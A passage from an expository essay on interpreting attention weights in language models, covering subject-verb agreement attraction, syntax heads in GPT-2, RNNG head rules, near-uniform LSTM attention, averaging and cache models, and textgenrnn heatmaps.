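The recurrent layer is a simple one, with no memory cell. Timkey and Linzen chose it over an LSTM because the LSTM's cell exists to carry information over long distances, and they wanted the model to need attention for that. They trained it on about 103 million words of Wikipedia from 15 random seeds, that is, 15 different starting values for its parameters. Five of these models learned only to predict the next word. The other ten also learned to give every word a grammatical tag from combinatory categorial grammar, which describes what the word combines with (a verb might need a subject on its left and an object on its right). A weight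 $\alpha$, unrelated to the attention weights, sets how much the tagging counts in the total training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{next word}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{tagging}}$$

Five of the ten models used $\alpha = 1$ and five used $\alpha = 5$. The table gives average test perplexities.

| Model | No tagging | $\alpha = 1$ | $\alpha = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attention head | 61.8 | 63.3 | 75.1 |
| The same without attention | 75.1 | 76.2 | 92.3 |
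| LSTM, one layer | 66.0 | 67.6 | 79.4 |
| LSTM, two layers | 61.2 | 65.3 | 77.6 |

The model was designed to rely on attention, and it predicts much worse without it. With attention, it predicts about as well as a two-layer LSTM with a similar number of parameters.

Tagging accuracy, by contrast, did not drop significantly without attention. It fell from 84.4 to 83.9 percent at $\alpha = 1$ and from 86.0 to 85.1 percent at $\alpha = 5$. Perhaps this is because the tag for "are" records that the verb needs a subject but not which word the subject is, so nearby words are usually enough.

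### Subjects and their verbs

Timkey and Linzen used an automatic parser to collect about 17,000 subject-verb pairs from their validation and test texts. For each pair, they checked whether the subject had the largest attention weight of all the earlier words when the model read the verb.

That moment comes one step later than in the *hängt ... ab* example, where the weights were computed before the word they seemed to explain. Here the verb helps form the query, so the weights can depend on which verb it is, and the model uses the context vector to predict the word after the verb.

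They plotted how often the subject received the largest weight, by its distance from the verb and by the number of nouns in between, and compared the results with two random baselines. One picked any earlier word, and the other, which is harder to beat, picked a noun from the stretch between subject and verb. The models put the largest weight on the subject significantly more often than chance. The ten models with the tagging objective did so more often than the five without it, even though tagging hardly needed attention.

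Splitting the pairs by distance is useful because a head that only favored recent words would fail on the distant pairs. But the head could still favor subjects at every step, just as the Recurrent Memory Network's grid could have reflected a fixed preference for verbs. The first noun of an English sentence is very often a subject, and the model could mark it as one in the key it stores.

### The drawer with the knives

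The main experiment used sentences that lead people to make agreement errors. Speakers who start with "the key to the cabinets" often continue with "are", although the subject, "key", is singular. Readers also slow down less at a wrong "are" when a plural noun like "cabinets" comes before it. Psycholinguists call this effect agreement attraction and the misleading noun the attractor.

Laurinavichyute and von der Malsburg (2022) point out that models of such errors in speech treat attraction as a matter of grammatical form alone. Their experiments showed that meaning can also cause it, an effect called semantic attraction. Participants memorized a verb, read the beginning of a sentence, and judged whether the verb could continue it. People are more willing to accept "cuts" after "the drawer with the knife" than after "the drawer with the handle", even though a drawer cannot cut bread.

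Timkey and Linzen gave their models the same sentences, slightly adapted, and measured relative attention. This is the subject's weight as a share of the weight on the two nouns together, at the verb:

$$\mathrm{RelAttn} = \frac{\alpha_{v,s}}{\alpha_{v,s} + \alpha_{v,n}}$$

Here $v$ is the verb, $s$ the subject and $n$ the other noun. They treated this share as the probability that a reader would retrieve the subject and so notice that the verb doesn't fit. They also recorded surprisal, the negative log probability of the verb, which is high when the verb is unexpected.

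In the four sentences below, "cut" is wrong for "drawer" in both number and meaning. The last two columns give the change from the first row, averaged over all sentences of that type.

| Beginning | Verb | Attractor matches in | Relative attention | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drawer with the handle really | cut | nothing | | |
| The drawer with the handles really | cut | number | −0.08 | −0.49 |
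| The drawer with the knife really | cut | meaning | −0.05 | −0.35 |
| The drawer with the knives really | cut | both | −0.11 | −0.88 |

(The published table prints the attention effects for meaning with a plus sign. The text describes a decrease, and the other coefficients add up only if it is one.)

Both kinds of attractor drew weight away from the subject, in line with the human errors. The effects were roughly additive, as they were for people. For relative attention, the two single effects sum to 0.13 and the joint effect is 0.11, a difference that just misses significance (p = 0.053). The overall pattern was the same with or without tagging, so it appeared even in models trained only to predict the next word.

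In their judgments, people were about equally prone to both kinds of attraction. The model's predictions, measured by surprisal, showed the same pattern, but its relative attention did not. In sentences with a single violation, an attractor that matched in number lowered relative attention by 0.07, significantly more than the 0.03 for one that matched in meaning.

The weights differed most from people's judgments in the sentences without an attractor. Participants rejected the verb 75 to 90 percent of the time, while relative attention was only 0.53 to 0.56. A head that did not distinguish between the two nouns would score 0.50. A drop of 0.11 from the 0.53 to 0.56 range puts the score below 0.50, which means that "knives" gets slightly more weight than "drawer".

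Timkey and Linzen found that the weights often spread over many positions, and they suggest that this breadth may simply be the best strategy for predicting words. The explanation is incomplete, because weight on other words cancels out of relative attention. By the softmax formula, the measure depends only on the difference between the two nouns' scores:

$$\mathrm{RelAttn} = \sigma(e_{v,s} - e_{v,n})$$

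A relative attention of 0.55 corresponds to a difference of 0.2 between the two nouns' scores, whereas 75 to 90 percent would require a difference of 1.1 to 2.2. Weights of 0.50 and 0.41 give the same 0.55 as weights of 0.05 and 0.041. Relative attention is low because the two nouns have nearly equal scores, which one would also expect if most words' scores are close together. Timkey and Linzen propose penalizing spread-out weights during training, though such a penalty had mixed results when Liu and colleagues tried it in their LSTM.

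Every sentence in the experiment also contains an error, a mismatch between subject and verb, so relative attention may well be higher in ordinary text.

The design also does not rule out an explanation without cue matching. In the drawer sentences, the plurals "handles" and "knives" occur only before plural verbs, so relative attention would fall in the same way if the head gave plural nouns more weight whatever the verb.

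A later model allowed a more direct test. Timkey, Dillon and Linzen presented it in *A Rational Neural Network Model of Memory Retrieval for Syntactic Dependency Resolution* at the Architectures and Mechanisms for Language Processing conference in Saarbrücken in September 2026. It is also a recurrent network with one attention head, but it builds a grammatical analysis as it reads, and it is trained on which word to retrieve. They gave the model "The poster with the slogan is" and kept the query from "is". Then they replaced the stored vectors with those from "The posters with the slogan" and recomputed the weights. If the query were specific to singular nouns, the weight on the subject should have dropped.

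It did not, and changing the meaning of the subject had no effect either. Only adding or removing a subject that still lacked its verb affected retrieval. Because the query stayed fixed, this result is better evidence of what the head responds to than any difference in relative attention. It doesn't necessarily contradict the drawer experiment, since these sentences were grammatical and the head had been trained to find the right word. Timkey and colleagues suggest that cues from meaning matter when structure alone doesn't identify the right word, as in sentences with several nested clauses.

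However, making attention more like human memory doesn't reliably improve a model's predictions of human reading times. Bu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static and Linear*, trained small transformers with several limits on attention, such as a penalty for distance or a learned forgetting gate, and used the models' surprisal to predict reading times. No limit significantly improved on ordinary attention, and restricting each layer to a window of a few words made the predictions significantly worse. They did not vary the number of heads, so their results don't settle the case for a single retrieval per word.

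### One head among 144

For comparison, Timkey and Linzen ran the same sentences through GPT-2, using four heads that earlier researchers had picked out because their largest weight tends to fall on the subject of a verb. GPT-2's surprisal showed both kinds of attraction. The individual heads did not:

| Head | Effect of a match in number | Effect of a match in meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 4, head 3 | −0.09 | not significant |
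| Layer 3, head 6 | not significant | −0.09 |
| Layer 6, head 0 | −0.13 | not significant |
| Layer 2, head 9 | −0.01 | not significant |

GPT-2 might seem to find subjects by grammatical number if we plotted only the first head, or by meaning if we plotted only the second. Averaging the heads would hide this difference, and there is no obvious way to decide how much each head should count.

The contrast is less certain than it looks in the table. Finding one effect significant and another not significant is weak evidence that the two differ. The direct comparison between number and meaning was not significant for the first two heads (p = 0.076 and 0.069), though it was for head 0 in layer 6. The heads probably differ in some way, but these results don't establish a neat division of labor between them.

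In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, the same researchers (Timkey and Linzen, 2026) tested whether these heads matter to GPT-2's predictions. They used sentences like "The woman by the window is", followed by "amused", which suits the woman, or "dusty", which suits the window. They scored GPT-2's preference between the two words on a scale where 1 matches its preference after "The woman is" and 0 matches its preference after "The window is". The unaltered model averaged 0.94. When they forced all four heads to put their entire weight on "window", the average fell to 0.72, so GPT-2 still mostly treated the woman as the subject.

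Forcing four randomly chosen heads onto the wrong noun often had nearly as large an effect as forcing the four subject heads. The subject heads had a significantly larger effect than random ones on a measure that covered the whole vocabulary, but not on the measure based on these word pairs. The experiment had only 46 usable sentences, all of one type, but it is a clear case where weights follow a grammatical relation yet have a limited effect on the prediction that relation should govern.

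Other heads can strongly affect a model's predictions. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, studied how Pythia, a family of transformers with public snapshots from throughout training, learns to choose between "is" and "are" after "the key to the cabinet". In the final version of the one-billion-parameter model, a single head carries most of the information about the subject's grammatical number to the position where the model predicts the verb. The results probably differ because the researchers chose their heads differently. The GPT-2 heads were chosen by where their weights fell, whereas Yao and colleagues looked for heads whose output, when altered, changed the choice of verb.

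They also found that the important head can change. Early in training, two other heads mostly performed this function. Accuracy was 99 percent then and 95 percent at the end, so the model behaved much the same even though it relied on different heads. A heatmap of one head from one snapshot would not have shown this change.

### The head of a phrase

In linguistics, the head of a phrase is the word that determines the phrase's grammatical character, such as "hour" in "the final hour". In *What Do Recurrent Neural Network Grammars Learn About Syntax?*, Kuncoro, Ballesteros and colleagues (2016) asked whether attention weights would pick out such heads.

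A recurrent neural network grammar generates a sentence together with its tree of phrases. At each step it opens a phrase, adds a word, or closes a phrase. When it closes one, it combines the vectors of the parts into a single vector for the whole. Kuncoro and colleagues made this combination a weighted sum, so the weights in their model divide attention among the parts of one phrase, not among all the words of the history:

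$$
\begin{aligned}
\alpha_i &= \mathrm{softmax}_i\big(c_i^{\top} V [u; o]\big), \qquad m = \sum_i \alpha_i c_i\\
g &= \sigma(W_1 t + W_2 m + b), \qquad c = g \odot t + (1-g) \odot m
\end{aligned}
$$

The vectors $c_i$ represent the parts, $u$ is the model's current state, and $o$ and $t$ are learned vectors for the phrase's label, such as "noun phrase". The gate $g$ sets how much of the final vector $c$ comes from the label and how much from the parts. The training data contained the trees and their labels, so the model learned grammar from examples, but the data did not mark the heads.

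The model was good for its time. It had a perplexity of 100.9 on the Penn Treebank, against 113.4 for an LSTM in the same comparison. Its weights were also concentrated. For every phrase type, they were on average about as spread out as an even choice among fewer than two parts. These are some of the examples that Kuncoro and colleagues print:

| Phrase | Weights |
|---|---|
| the + final + hour | 0.00, 0.18, 0.81 |
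| of + noun phrase | 0.97, 0.03 |
| handle + noun phrase | 0.09, 0.91 |
| did + n't + verb phrase | 0.39, 0.60, 0.01 |
| verb phrase + and + verb phrase | 0.15, 0.83, 0.02 |

In simple noun phrases, most of the weight falls on the last noun and almost none on "the", as a linguist would expect. In prepositional phrases, the weight centers on the preposition, which agrees with some sets of head rules but not others. In verb phrases made of a verb and its object, the weight goes to the object, although all the established rules treat the verb as the head.

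Kuncoro and colleagues took the part of each phrase with the largest weight as its head and used these heads to convert whole trees into links between words. The links matched those from a standard set of rules by Michael Collins 49.8 percent of the time and those from the Stanford rules 40.4 percent. Against the Collins rules, the links were wrong for about 90 percent of verbs and half of nouns, but for only 30 percent of determiners and 6 percent of particles.

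Kuncoro and colleagues conclude that the model infers head rules to a large extent. That is a generous reading of an agreement of one half, especially without a simple baseline such as always choosing the last part. However, the weights on noun phrases and prepositional phrases do look systematic rather than accidental.

Kuncoro and colleagues hypothesize that a verb phrase may center on its noun, which would explain why the weights favor the noun over the verb. A more modest explanation is that the weights reflect the architecture. Each verb phrase is already labeled as one, and the gate passes that label into the final vector, so the weights may favor the parts of the phrase that add information the label lacks. They also trained a version without labels, which parsed almost as well. If its weights moved back toward the verb, that would support the more modest explanation.

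The conjunctions are a reason not to take any of these weights too literally. In one phrase that joins two noun phrases, "and" gets a weight of 0.98 and each noun phrase gets 0.01. Later steps of the model use only a finished phrase's combined vector, so taken literally, the weights would mean that the model keeps the "and" and discards nearly everything it joins.

Later work kept phrases as the units and applied attention to more of the sentence. *Composition, Attention, or Both?* (2022) added attention over earlier structure to a model that builds phrase vectors, tested phrase building and attention separately, and found that each made the model handle syntax more as people do.

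The single-head model stored one key and value per word, leaving aside whether memory also holds phrases. In *If Attention Serves as a Cognitive Model of Human Memory Retrieval*, Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2025) compared a transformer that attends to finished phrases as single units with one that attends only to words. For each, they computed how evenly the weights spread over earlier positions, on the theory that a more even spread means harder retrieval and slower reading. Both measures helped predict the reading times of 180 people, even after accounting for surprisal and word frequency. The phrase-based measure improved the fit by 96 units of log-likelihood and the word-based one by 35, and the two together did better than either alone.

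Unlike readers, the phrase-based model received the correct tree for each sentence in advance. But Yoshida and colleagues obtained similar results with trees that a recurrent neural network grammar proposed word by word. The effects are small, about 3 milliseconds for a typical change in the phrase-based measure, compared with an average of 335 milliseconds per word.

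## Why do some models attend only to the last few words, or to all words alike?

Many attention layers learn no clear preference for particular kinds of words, such as subjects. In 2017 two groups added attention to LSTM language models and got better perplexity, but the weights rarely singled out particular words. Daniluk and colleagues' models put most of the weight on about the last five positions, while Salton and colleagues' models spread it almost evenly over the sentence. In both cases a simpler model with no learned attention weights predicted about as well. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from having access to earlier states, and little from choosing among them.

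### Three jobs for one vector

In plain attention, the LSTM's output vector $h_t$ has three uses. The model predicts the next word from it, later compares it with new queries as a key, and retrieves it as a value. Daniluk and colleagues suspected that these uses get in each other's way. A vector that makes "fish" likely after "thanks for all the" may be a poor label for finding that place again ten words later. They cut the vector into three equal parts, a key $k_t$, a value $v_t$ and a part $p_t$ used only for prediction:

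$$
\begin{aligned}
h_t &= [k_t;\, v_t;\, p_t], \qquad e_{t,i} = w^{\top}\tanh(W_Y k_i + W_h k_t)\\
z_t &= \sum_i \alpha_{t,i}\, v_i, \qquad h^{*}_t = \tanh(W_r z_t + W_x p_t)
\end{aligned}
$$

They trained this key-value-predict model on 7,500 Wikipedia articles about people, cities, countries, universities and novels, because they expected such articles to refer back often to earlier names. An LSTM without attention had a test perplexity of 85.2. The table gives the results with attention, by the number of earlier positions in the memory.

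| Model | LSTM units | 1 position | 5 | 10 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent Memory Network | 300 | 83.5 | 80.5 | 80.3 | 80.1 |
| Plain attention | 296 | 82.2 | 82.2 | 82.0 | 82.8 |
| Separate key and value | 560 | 78.7 | 79.0 | 78.2 | 78.9 |
| Key-value-predict | 834 | 76.1 | 75.8 | 76.0 | 75.8 |

The best score, 75.8, is 9.4 points better than the plain LSTM's. But a memory of one position, where the attention weight is always 1, gives 76.1, so 9.1 of the 9.4 points are gained without choosing between positions. With plain attention, a memory of one position likewise gives 3.0 of the 3.2 points gained.

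The Recurrent Memory Network does benefit from a longer window, mostly as the window grows from one position to five. Its memory holds word embeddings, so each added position supplies a word that the LSTM may have only partly retained. But the benefit need not come from the attention weights, since Miculicich Werlen and colleagues found that a plain average of earlier embeddings worked as well as learned weights.

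Averaged over the test set, the weights agreed with these scores. All the models put most of their weight on recent positions, although those that stored LSTM outputs looked further back more often than the Recurrent Memory Network did. So Daniluk and colleagues tried leaving attention out. Their N-gram RNN splits each output vector into parts, one for predicting the next word, one for the word after that, and so on. It then joins the parts that are due at the current step:

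$$h^{*}_t = \tanh\left(W\,[h^{(1)}_t;\; h^{(2)}_{t-1};\; h^{(3)}_{t-2};\; \dots]\right)$$

Each distance has its own fixed block of $W$, so the model treats the word three places back the same way for every prediction. The 4-gram version reached a perplexity of 75.9, nearly the same as key-value-predict attention, and Daniluk and colleagues present this similarity as their main finding.

It is less clear why both models did better than the LSTM, because they also had more units. Daniluk and colleagues kept the total number of parameters equal, and nearly all of those parameters are in the output layer, which has a row for each of 77,000 words. When only a third of the LSTM's output goes to that layer, the layer needs fewer parameters, which leaves room for a much wider LSTM (834 units instead of 300, and 968 in the 4-gram RNN). Some of the gain may come from this extra width. The comparison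 doesn't include a control with 834 units, a narrow output layer and no access to earlier states, which would have separated the effect of width from the effect of access to earlier states.

The attention windows were also too short to support the conclusion that attentive models "fail to exploit long-range dependencies". The longest window had fifteen positions, while the average sentence in the corpus has 25 tokens. Training passed the error signal back through only 20 steps, so the models had little chance to learn what to store for later.

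The Children's Book Test, which asks for a word missing from a story, provides somewhat better evidence. Key-value-predict attention raised accuracy from 78.6 to 80.3 percent on prepositions and from 81.9 to 82.9 percent on verbs, but on names it scored 52.8 percent against the LSTM's 52.3. Several systems built for question answering got more than 70 percent of the names right, so the stories contained useful information that the attention layer did not supply.

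### Weights that stay almost equal

Salton and colleagues let the memory grow to cover the whole sentence so far. Their Attentive RNN-LM reached a perplexity of 70.1 on the Penn Treebank with the query-free score and 70.7 with the state-dependent one, compared with 82.7 for an earlier LSTM with the same number of units. But their model also used one matrix for both input embeddings and output words, which tends to help by itself, while the earlier LSTM used separate matrices. They don't report results for an otherwise identical model without attention, so it is unknown how much of the improvement comes from attention.

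Salton and colleagues plotted the weights for four sentences, two with long noun phrases and two with relative clauses. They wrote that neither version "worked as a proper attention mechanism". The weights were nearly equal across each row, and the two scores gave very similar plots. Four sentences are a small sample, but a distant word should matter in each, so they were a good test of whether the attention layer selects words. The plots come from models trained on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Salton and colleagues say the Penn Treebank models behaved similarly.

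The even weights of the state-dependent version are the more surprising, because it could have changed its ranking at every word and hardly did.

Its formulas also match those of the plain attention model in which Daniluk and colleagues found weights concentrated on recent words, apart from a bias term, so the equations alone do not determine the pattern. The two groups used different texts and LSTM sizes. Salton and colleagues cleared the memory at every sentence, while Daniluk and colleagues let the window run across sentences. One group averaged the weights over a test set, and the other printed examples. Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time, so it is hard to say which of them matters.

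Salton and colleagues think the even weights are useful because the context vector carries the beginning of the sentence forward without weakening it, so the LSTM has less need to keep it in its own state. They compare the effect to a shortcut connection, which strengthens a signal by passing it around a layer.

There may be a duller reason as well. As in the Recurrent Memory Network, the initial parameters are so small that the weights begin training almost equal. How strongly training then pushes on one score follows from the softmax formula:

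$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial e_{t,i}} = \alpha_{t,i}\; g^{\top}(h_i - z_t), \qquad g = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_t}$$

$L$ is the training loss, and $g$ describes how the loss would change with the context vector. With twenty stored states and even weights, $\alpha_{t,i}$ is 0.05, which makes the gradient for each attention score small. It is smaller still if the stored states resemble their average, as neighboring hidden states often do. Meanwhile, the rest of the network can adapt to the average, which is available from the first training step. Nearly equal weights after training may thus mean that an average is the best thing to retrieve, or only that training did little to move the weights from their starting values.

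The context vector could not replace the current state. Salton and colleagues also tried predicting from the context vector $z_t$ alone, without the direct path from the current state, and mention in a footnote that the results were far below earlier work.

### Replacing the weights with an average

If the weights are almost equal anyway, one can drop them. Salton and Kelleher (2019), in *Persistence pays off*, built an Averaging RNN-LM that computes the context vector without any scores:

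$$z_t = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=0}^{t-1} h_i, \qquad h_0 = 0$$

The table compares its test perplexities with those of the attentive versions and of the AWD-LSTM, a carefully regularized LSTM with neither attention nor a memory of past states.

| Model | Penn Treebank | WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attentive, state-dependent score | 70.7 | 70.8 |
| Attentive, query-free score | 70.1 | 69.7 |
| Plain average | 69.9 | 71.3 |
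| AWD-LSTM | 57.3 | 65.8 |

The average did as well as learned weights on the Penn Treebank, but on WikiText-2 its perplexity was 2.3 percent higher than that of the query-free version. The nearly even heatmaps came from the WikiText-2 models, so differences between weights that look negligible in a plot may have improved predictions slightly.

Salton and Kelleher attribute the success of averaging to the LSTM's gates. If the gates keep a piece of information for three steps, it is present in three stored states and an average counts it three times, while information that the gates drop at once is counted once. The longer first version of the paper (Salton and Kelleher, 2018) illustrates this with a diagram of memory cells, in which one item lasts three steps and another lasts two. Both are gone from the cell by the time the model predicts, but the average still contains them in proportion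 to how long they lasted. On this view, the Attentive RNN-LM, with its even weights, had already been relying on the gates to determine how much each piece of information counted.

A rough calculation shows the size of the effect. Suppose some content enters a unit once, the forget value is a constant $f$, and we ignore the output gate and the tanh. The average over the following $n$ states then contains the fraction

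$$\frac{1 + f + f^2 + \dots + f^{\,n-1}}{n} = \frac{1 - f^{\,n}}{n(1-f)}$$

of the original content. For $f = 0.9$ and fifty states that is about 20 percent, while the current state has only half of one percent left. For $f = 0.5$ it is 4 percent. So averaging does bring faded content back, and it does favor units that hold on to their content. (In a real LSTM the gates change at every step, and the constant powers become products of different gate values.)

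Salton and Kelleher take the similar perplexities as a sign that their hypothesis is correct, but the experiment doesn't establish this, because they did not measure what the gates kept or whether the content that lasted longest was what improved the predictions. An average could help even if the gates kept content more or less at random, for instance by summarizing the topic of the sentence or by giving the error signal a short route back to early words.

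The models being compared also differed in more than their attention weights. Salton and Kelleher set the initial bias of the forget gates to 1, where the earlier models had 0. This raises the forget value at the start of training from 0.5 to about 0.73, so content takes 3.2 tokens to fade by a factor of $e$ instead of 1.4. They also found it helpful to include the zero vector $h_0$, which multiplies the true average by $(t-1)/t$. The context vector is therefore at half strength when one state is stored and at 95 percent when nineteen are, and its size gives the model some information about how far into the sentence it is. With a single score reported for each model, a difference of 0.2 points could also be due to chance.

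Averaging probably also works only up to a certain length of text. When Salton and Kelleher waited longer before clearing the model's memory, performance dropped. They suspect that the averages all become similar over a long text.

The AWD-LSTM stored no earlier states, yet it predicted far better than the attentive and averaging models. Any information it used about earlier words must therefore have passed through its recurrent state.

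### How far back the LSTM itself reaches

Khandelwal and colleagues studied an LSTM trained with the AWD-LSTM recipe. It draws on about 200 tokens of history but is insensitive to word order beyond the last 50. Local order mattered over an even shorter range, since shuffling 20 consecutive tokens made its predictions worse when they were the most recent 20 but had hardly any effect further back.

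The model also used different amounts of history depending on the word it was predicting. For a determiner such as "the", only the last ten or so words made a difference. The model used about 50 tokens to predict words that occurred at least 800 times in the training text, and more than 200 to predict rarer words. An attention plot averaged over a whole test set combines all these cases. Because common words make up much of any text, the plot can show attention falling steeply with distance even if the model attends to much older words when predicting a rare name.

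Khandelwal and colleagues then asked how the LSTM repeats a word it has already seen. For words that had last occurred more than 50 tokens back, deleting just those occurrences raised perplexity by 2 percent, while deleting everything beyond 50 tokens raised it by 12 percent. For words that had occurred more recently, deleting the occurrences raised perplexity by almost 9 percent, while deleting the distant text raised it by about 3.5 percent. The model seems to reproduce recent words individually, but to use distant text as a general indication of the topic.

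This helps explain both attention patterns. If distant words matter mainly as a group, no single word needs a large weight, and an even average is a reasonable way to retrieve what they have in common. If attention falls on the last five LSTM outputs, each of those vectors can already contain some information from 200 tokens of text, so a short attention span does not show that the model uses only recent words.

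The LSTM in these experiments never had an attention layer, though, and one trained alongside attention might learn to keep different things. (The length of the stretch over which training passed the error signal back made no difference to the pattern, which suggests that the 20 steps of Daniluk and colleagues did not by themselves limit how much history their LSTM used.)

Work on current models suggests that attention affects what the recurrent part learns. Cabannes, Beck and colleagues (2025), in *Short window attention enables long-term memorization*, trained models of 1.4 billion parameters that alternate layers of xLSTM, a modern relative of the LSTM, with attention over a sliding window. A window of 2,048 tokens gave a slightly better perplexity on code than one of 128 (2.52 against 2.55). But the model with the short window was on average 16 percentage points more accurate at finding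 an item hidden in a long text. At 131,000 tokens, models with short windows solved about 30 percent of the simplest version of this task, while the one with the longest window solved almost none.

Cabannes and colleagues explain that most of what a model needs to predict the next token is nearby. A wide window covers nearly all of it during training, so the recurrent layers are trained little on carrying information further. The model with the shortest window they tried therefore had the best long-range recall. The result also shows why perplexity is a poor guide to long-range recall, since the model with the better perplexity could recall less.

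### When copying requires a choice

Attention is more selective in models that use the weights to copy a word. Grave, Joulin and Usunier (2016), in *Improving Neural Language Models with a Continuous Cache*, store each hidden state together with the word that came after it. When the current state resembles an old one, the word that followed back then becomes more likely now:

$$p_{\text{cache}}(w) \propto \sum_{i<t} \mathbb{1}[x_{i+1} = w]\, \exp(\theta\, h_t^{\top} h_i)$$

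The final prediction mixes this distribution with the LSTM's own. The cache needs no training, only a choice of $\theta$ and the mixing proportion on validation text. With $\theta = 0$, every position counts equally, and a word's cache probability is its share of the stored words. Grave and colleagues found that the selective cache could use longer histories than this uniform one. On WikiText-2, the selective cache lowered the LSTM's perplexity from 99.3 to 81.6 with 100 stored words and to 68.9 with 2,000.

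Khandelwal and colleagues found that the cache helped most where their LSTM was weakest, on words that had occurred only beyond the last 50 tokens. Perplexity on these words in WikiText-2 was 53 percent higher without the cache. The cache made predictions worse for words that had not occurred at all. In the examples they show, the cache distribution is concentrated on one word when copying succeeds and flat when there is nothing to copy.

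*Pointer Sentinel Mixture Models* (Merity, Xiong and colleagues, 2016) trains the copying step. The model's attention weights are the probabilities of repeating each of the last 100 words, and one extra entry in the softmax, the sentinel, takes the share that should go to the ordinary vocabulary. The weights on words can therefore be small when no earlier word fits. Perplexity on the Penn Treebank fell from 80.6 to 70.9. In one example, the model correctly puts nearly all the weight on the name "rosenthal", 65 positions back. In another, the next word is "noriega", but the model puts the weight on "gen. douglas", 97 positions back, a selective choice that a human reader would find sensible.

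Merity and colleagues also explain why copying requires selective weights. If ordinary attention divides its weight between "January" and "March", the blended vector may be closest to "February". A pointer instead gives each month its own probability. Blending does less harm when the model needs only the general subject of a passage.

LSTMs with ordinary attention can also benefit from a long memory. In *Single Headed Attention RNN*, Merity (2019) added one attention head, covering up to 5,000 earlier positions, to a four-layer character-level LSTM. The error fell from 1.330 to 1.076 bits per character. The true benefit is probably smaller, because the model without attention used settings chosen for the model with attention, and other LSTMs without attention had reached 1.195 and 1.146. Merity reported no attention weights, and we can't tell from the score alone whether the head picked out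 particular positions or averaged over thousands.

### Two baselines for a heatmap

Better prediction therefore doesn't show that the weights are selective. To show that, we have to compare the weights themselves with those a model would produce if it ignored the content of the words. One such baseline is uniform, with each of the $n$ entries in a row getting $1/n$. The other is recency, which uses the average weight $\bar{\alpha}_d$ at distance $d$ over a large amount of text.

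Comparing a weight with an even share can give a different result from comparing it with the average for its position. Suppose that in a window of fifteen words, the latest position gets 0.25 on average and the position seven words back gets 0.04. A weight of 0.20 on the latest word is three times an even share but lower than usual for that position. A weight of 0.12 seven words back is less than twice an even share but three times the average for that position, so it is the one that needs explaining, even though it looks paler in the heatmap. When the memory grows with the sentence, the averages should come from rows of the same length, because weights tend to shrink as the row gets longer.

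The recency baseline also guards against a scoring quirk that can give the latest word a high weight whether or not it is useful. Merity and colleagues point out that if a model compares its current state directly with a memory that includes that same state, the state's score against itself is its squared length, which is usually large. They avoid this by first transforming the state into a separate query.

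The grid of grammatical relations that Tran and colleagues printed already includes a recency baseline. The fixed threshold that Liu and colleagues used accounts for neither recency nor the equal weights that a model with no preference would assign. With four states in memory, each of those equal weights would be 0.25, so a threshold of 0.2, for example, would highlight all four words.

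## What can a weight express other than the importance of a word?

A weight well above both baselines may express something other than a word's importance for the next word. The heatmaps in *Interpreting with Attention and More* (iconix, 2018) suggest several other interpretations. Nadja Rhodes, who blogs as iconix, trained textgenrnn, a Python package for building text-generating LSTMs, on song reviews for ten passes through the data and recorded the attention weights while the model generated new text.

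When the model wrote "a nice reminder of summer", it gave a large weight to "nice" as it generated "reminder", and to "reminder" as it generated both "of" and "summer". In a longer phrase about the producer Joe Goddard, the name kept a large weight for many steps, especially "goddard". Much of the weight, especially early in a text, went to padding tokens, which fill the empty places in the model's window until there are enough words.

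Rhodes guesses that the model may have picked up on music writers' nostalgia for summer, and that it may favor words that are unusual for the collection, which would explain the name. She was surprised that the model had not learned to ignore the padding, and notes that she did not train it for long. She tested none of these guesses, and she says she cherry-picked the phrase about summer. The package's attention formula rules out one of her guesses.

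### One score per position

According to the *textgenrnn* documentation, the default model takes up to 40 characters, converts each to an embedding of 100 numbers, and passes them through two LSTM layers with 128 cells each. The embedding layer and both LSTM layers feed the attention layer, and the model computes the next character's probabilities from that layer's output. The package can also work with whole words, as it did for Rhodes. In one example in *text neural networks*, its developer, Max Woolf (minimaxir, 2018), uses a window of eight words.

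The attention code comes from DeepMoji, a model trained to predict emoji. According to the DeepMoji paper, *Using millions of emoji occurrences to learn any-domain representations for detecting sentiment* (2017), the layer multiplies each position's vector by a learned weight matrix and normalizes the results. The code that thomwolf (2017) published in *A Keras Attention Layer for DeepMoji model* does the same, with one learned number for each entry of the vector. Applied to textgenrnn, this gives

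$$
\begin{aligned}
u_i &= [x_i;\, h^{(1)}_i;\, h^{(2)}_i], \qquad e_i = w^{\top}u_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \mathrm{softmax}_i(e)\\
z &= \sum_i \alpha_i\, u_i, \qquad \hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(Vz + b)
\end{aligned}
$$

In the default model $u_i$ has 356 entries, so the attention layer learns only the 356 numbers in $w$. The score is query-free. The final LSTM state has processed the whole window, but it has no direct path to the output and contributes only through its own term in the weighted sum.

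The package predicts each token from a fixed number of previous ones. That design implies that the LSTM starts from a blank state and processes the whole window again for every new word. This loosens the constant ratio between two old weights in a query-free layer, because the stored states no longer stay the same. Splitting the score into its three parts shows what can change:

$$e_i = w_x^{\top}x_i + w_1^{\top}h^{(1)}_i + w_2^{\top}h^{(2)}_i$$

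The first term depends only on the word itself. The other two depend on the words to its left that are still in the window. They can also depend on the word's position in the window, since an LSTM that always starts at the left edge can in effect count its steps. Later words cannot change the score in an LSTM that processes text from left to right.

(The package also has a setting for LSTMs that run in both directions. With it, the states at "goddard" would reflect the words generated since, and the score could respond to them. Rhodes does not report which setting she used. What follows assumes the left-to-right one.)

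### The musician's name

Rhodes's heatmap shows the name "goddard" as a diagonal streak because each word moves one place toward the left edge at every step. Suppose "goddard" always has a score of 3 and the seven other words in a window of eight have scores of 0. The exponential of 3 is 20.09 and the exponential of 0 is 1, so "goddard" gets a weight of 20.09 / (20.09 + 7) = 0.74. If the words that enter the window also score about 0, "goddard" keeps a weight of about 0.74 for eight predictions in a row and then leaves the window.

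A single learned preference would produce all eight of those bright squares, giving the name the same weight whether the next word was "which", "released" or "now". The squares therefore don't show that predicting each word required the name, or that the name mattered more to one of those words than to another. The name may still have helped, since its vector entered the context vector every time and could have kept the text on the subject of electronic music.

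Rhodes's guess about unusual words fits this formula well. She suggests that the weights may follow TF-IDF, a measure of how characteristic a word is of one document in a collection:

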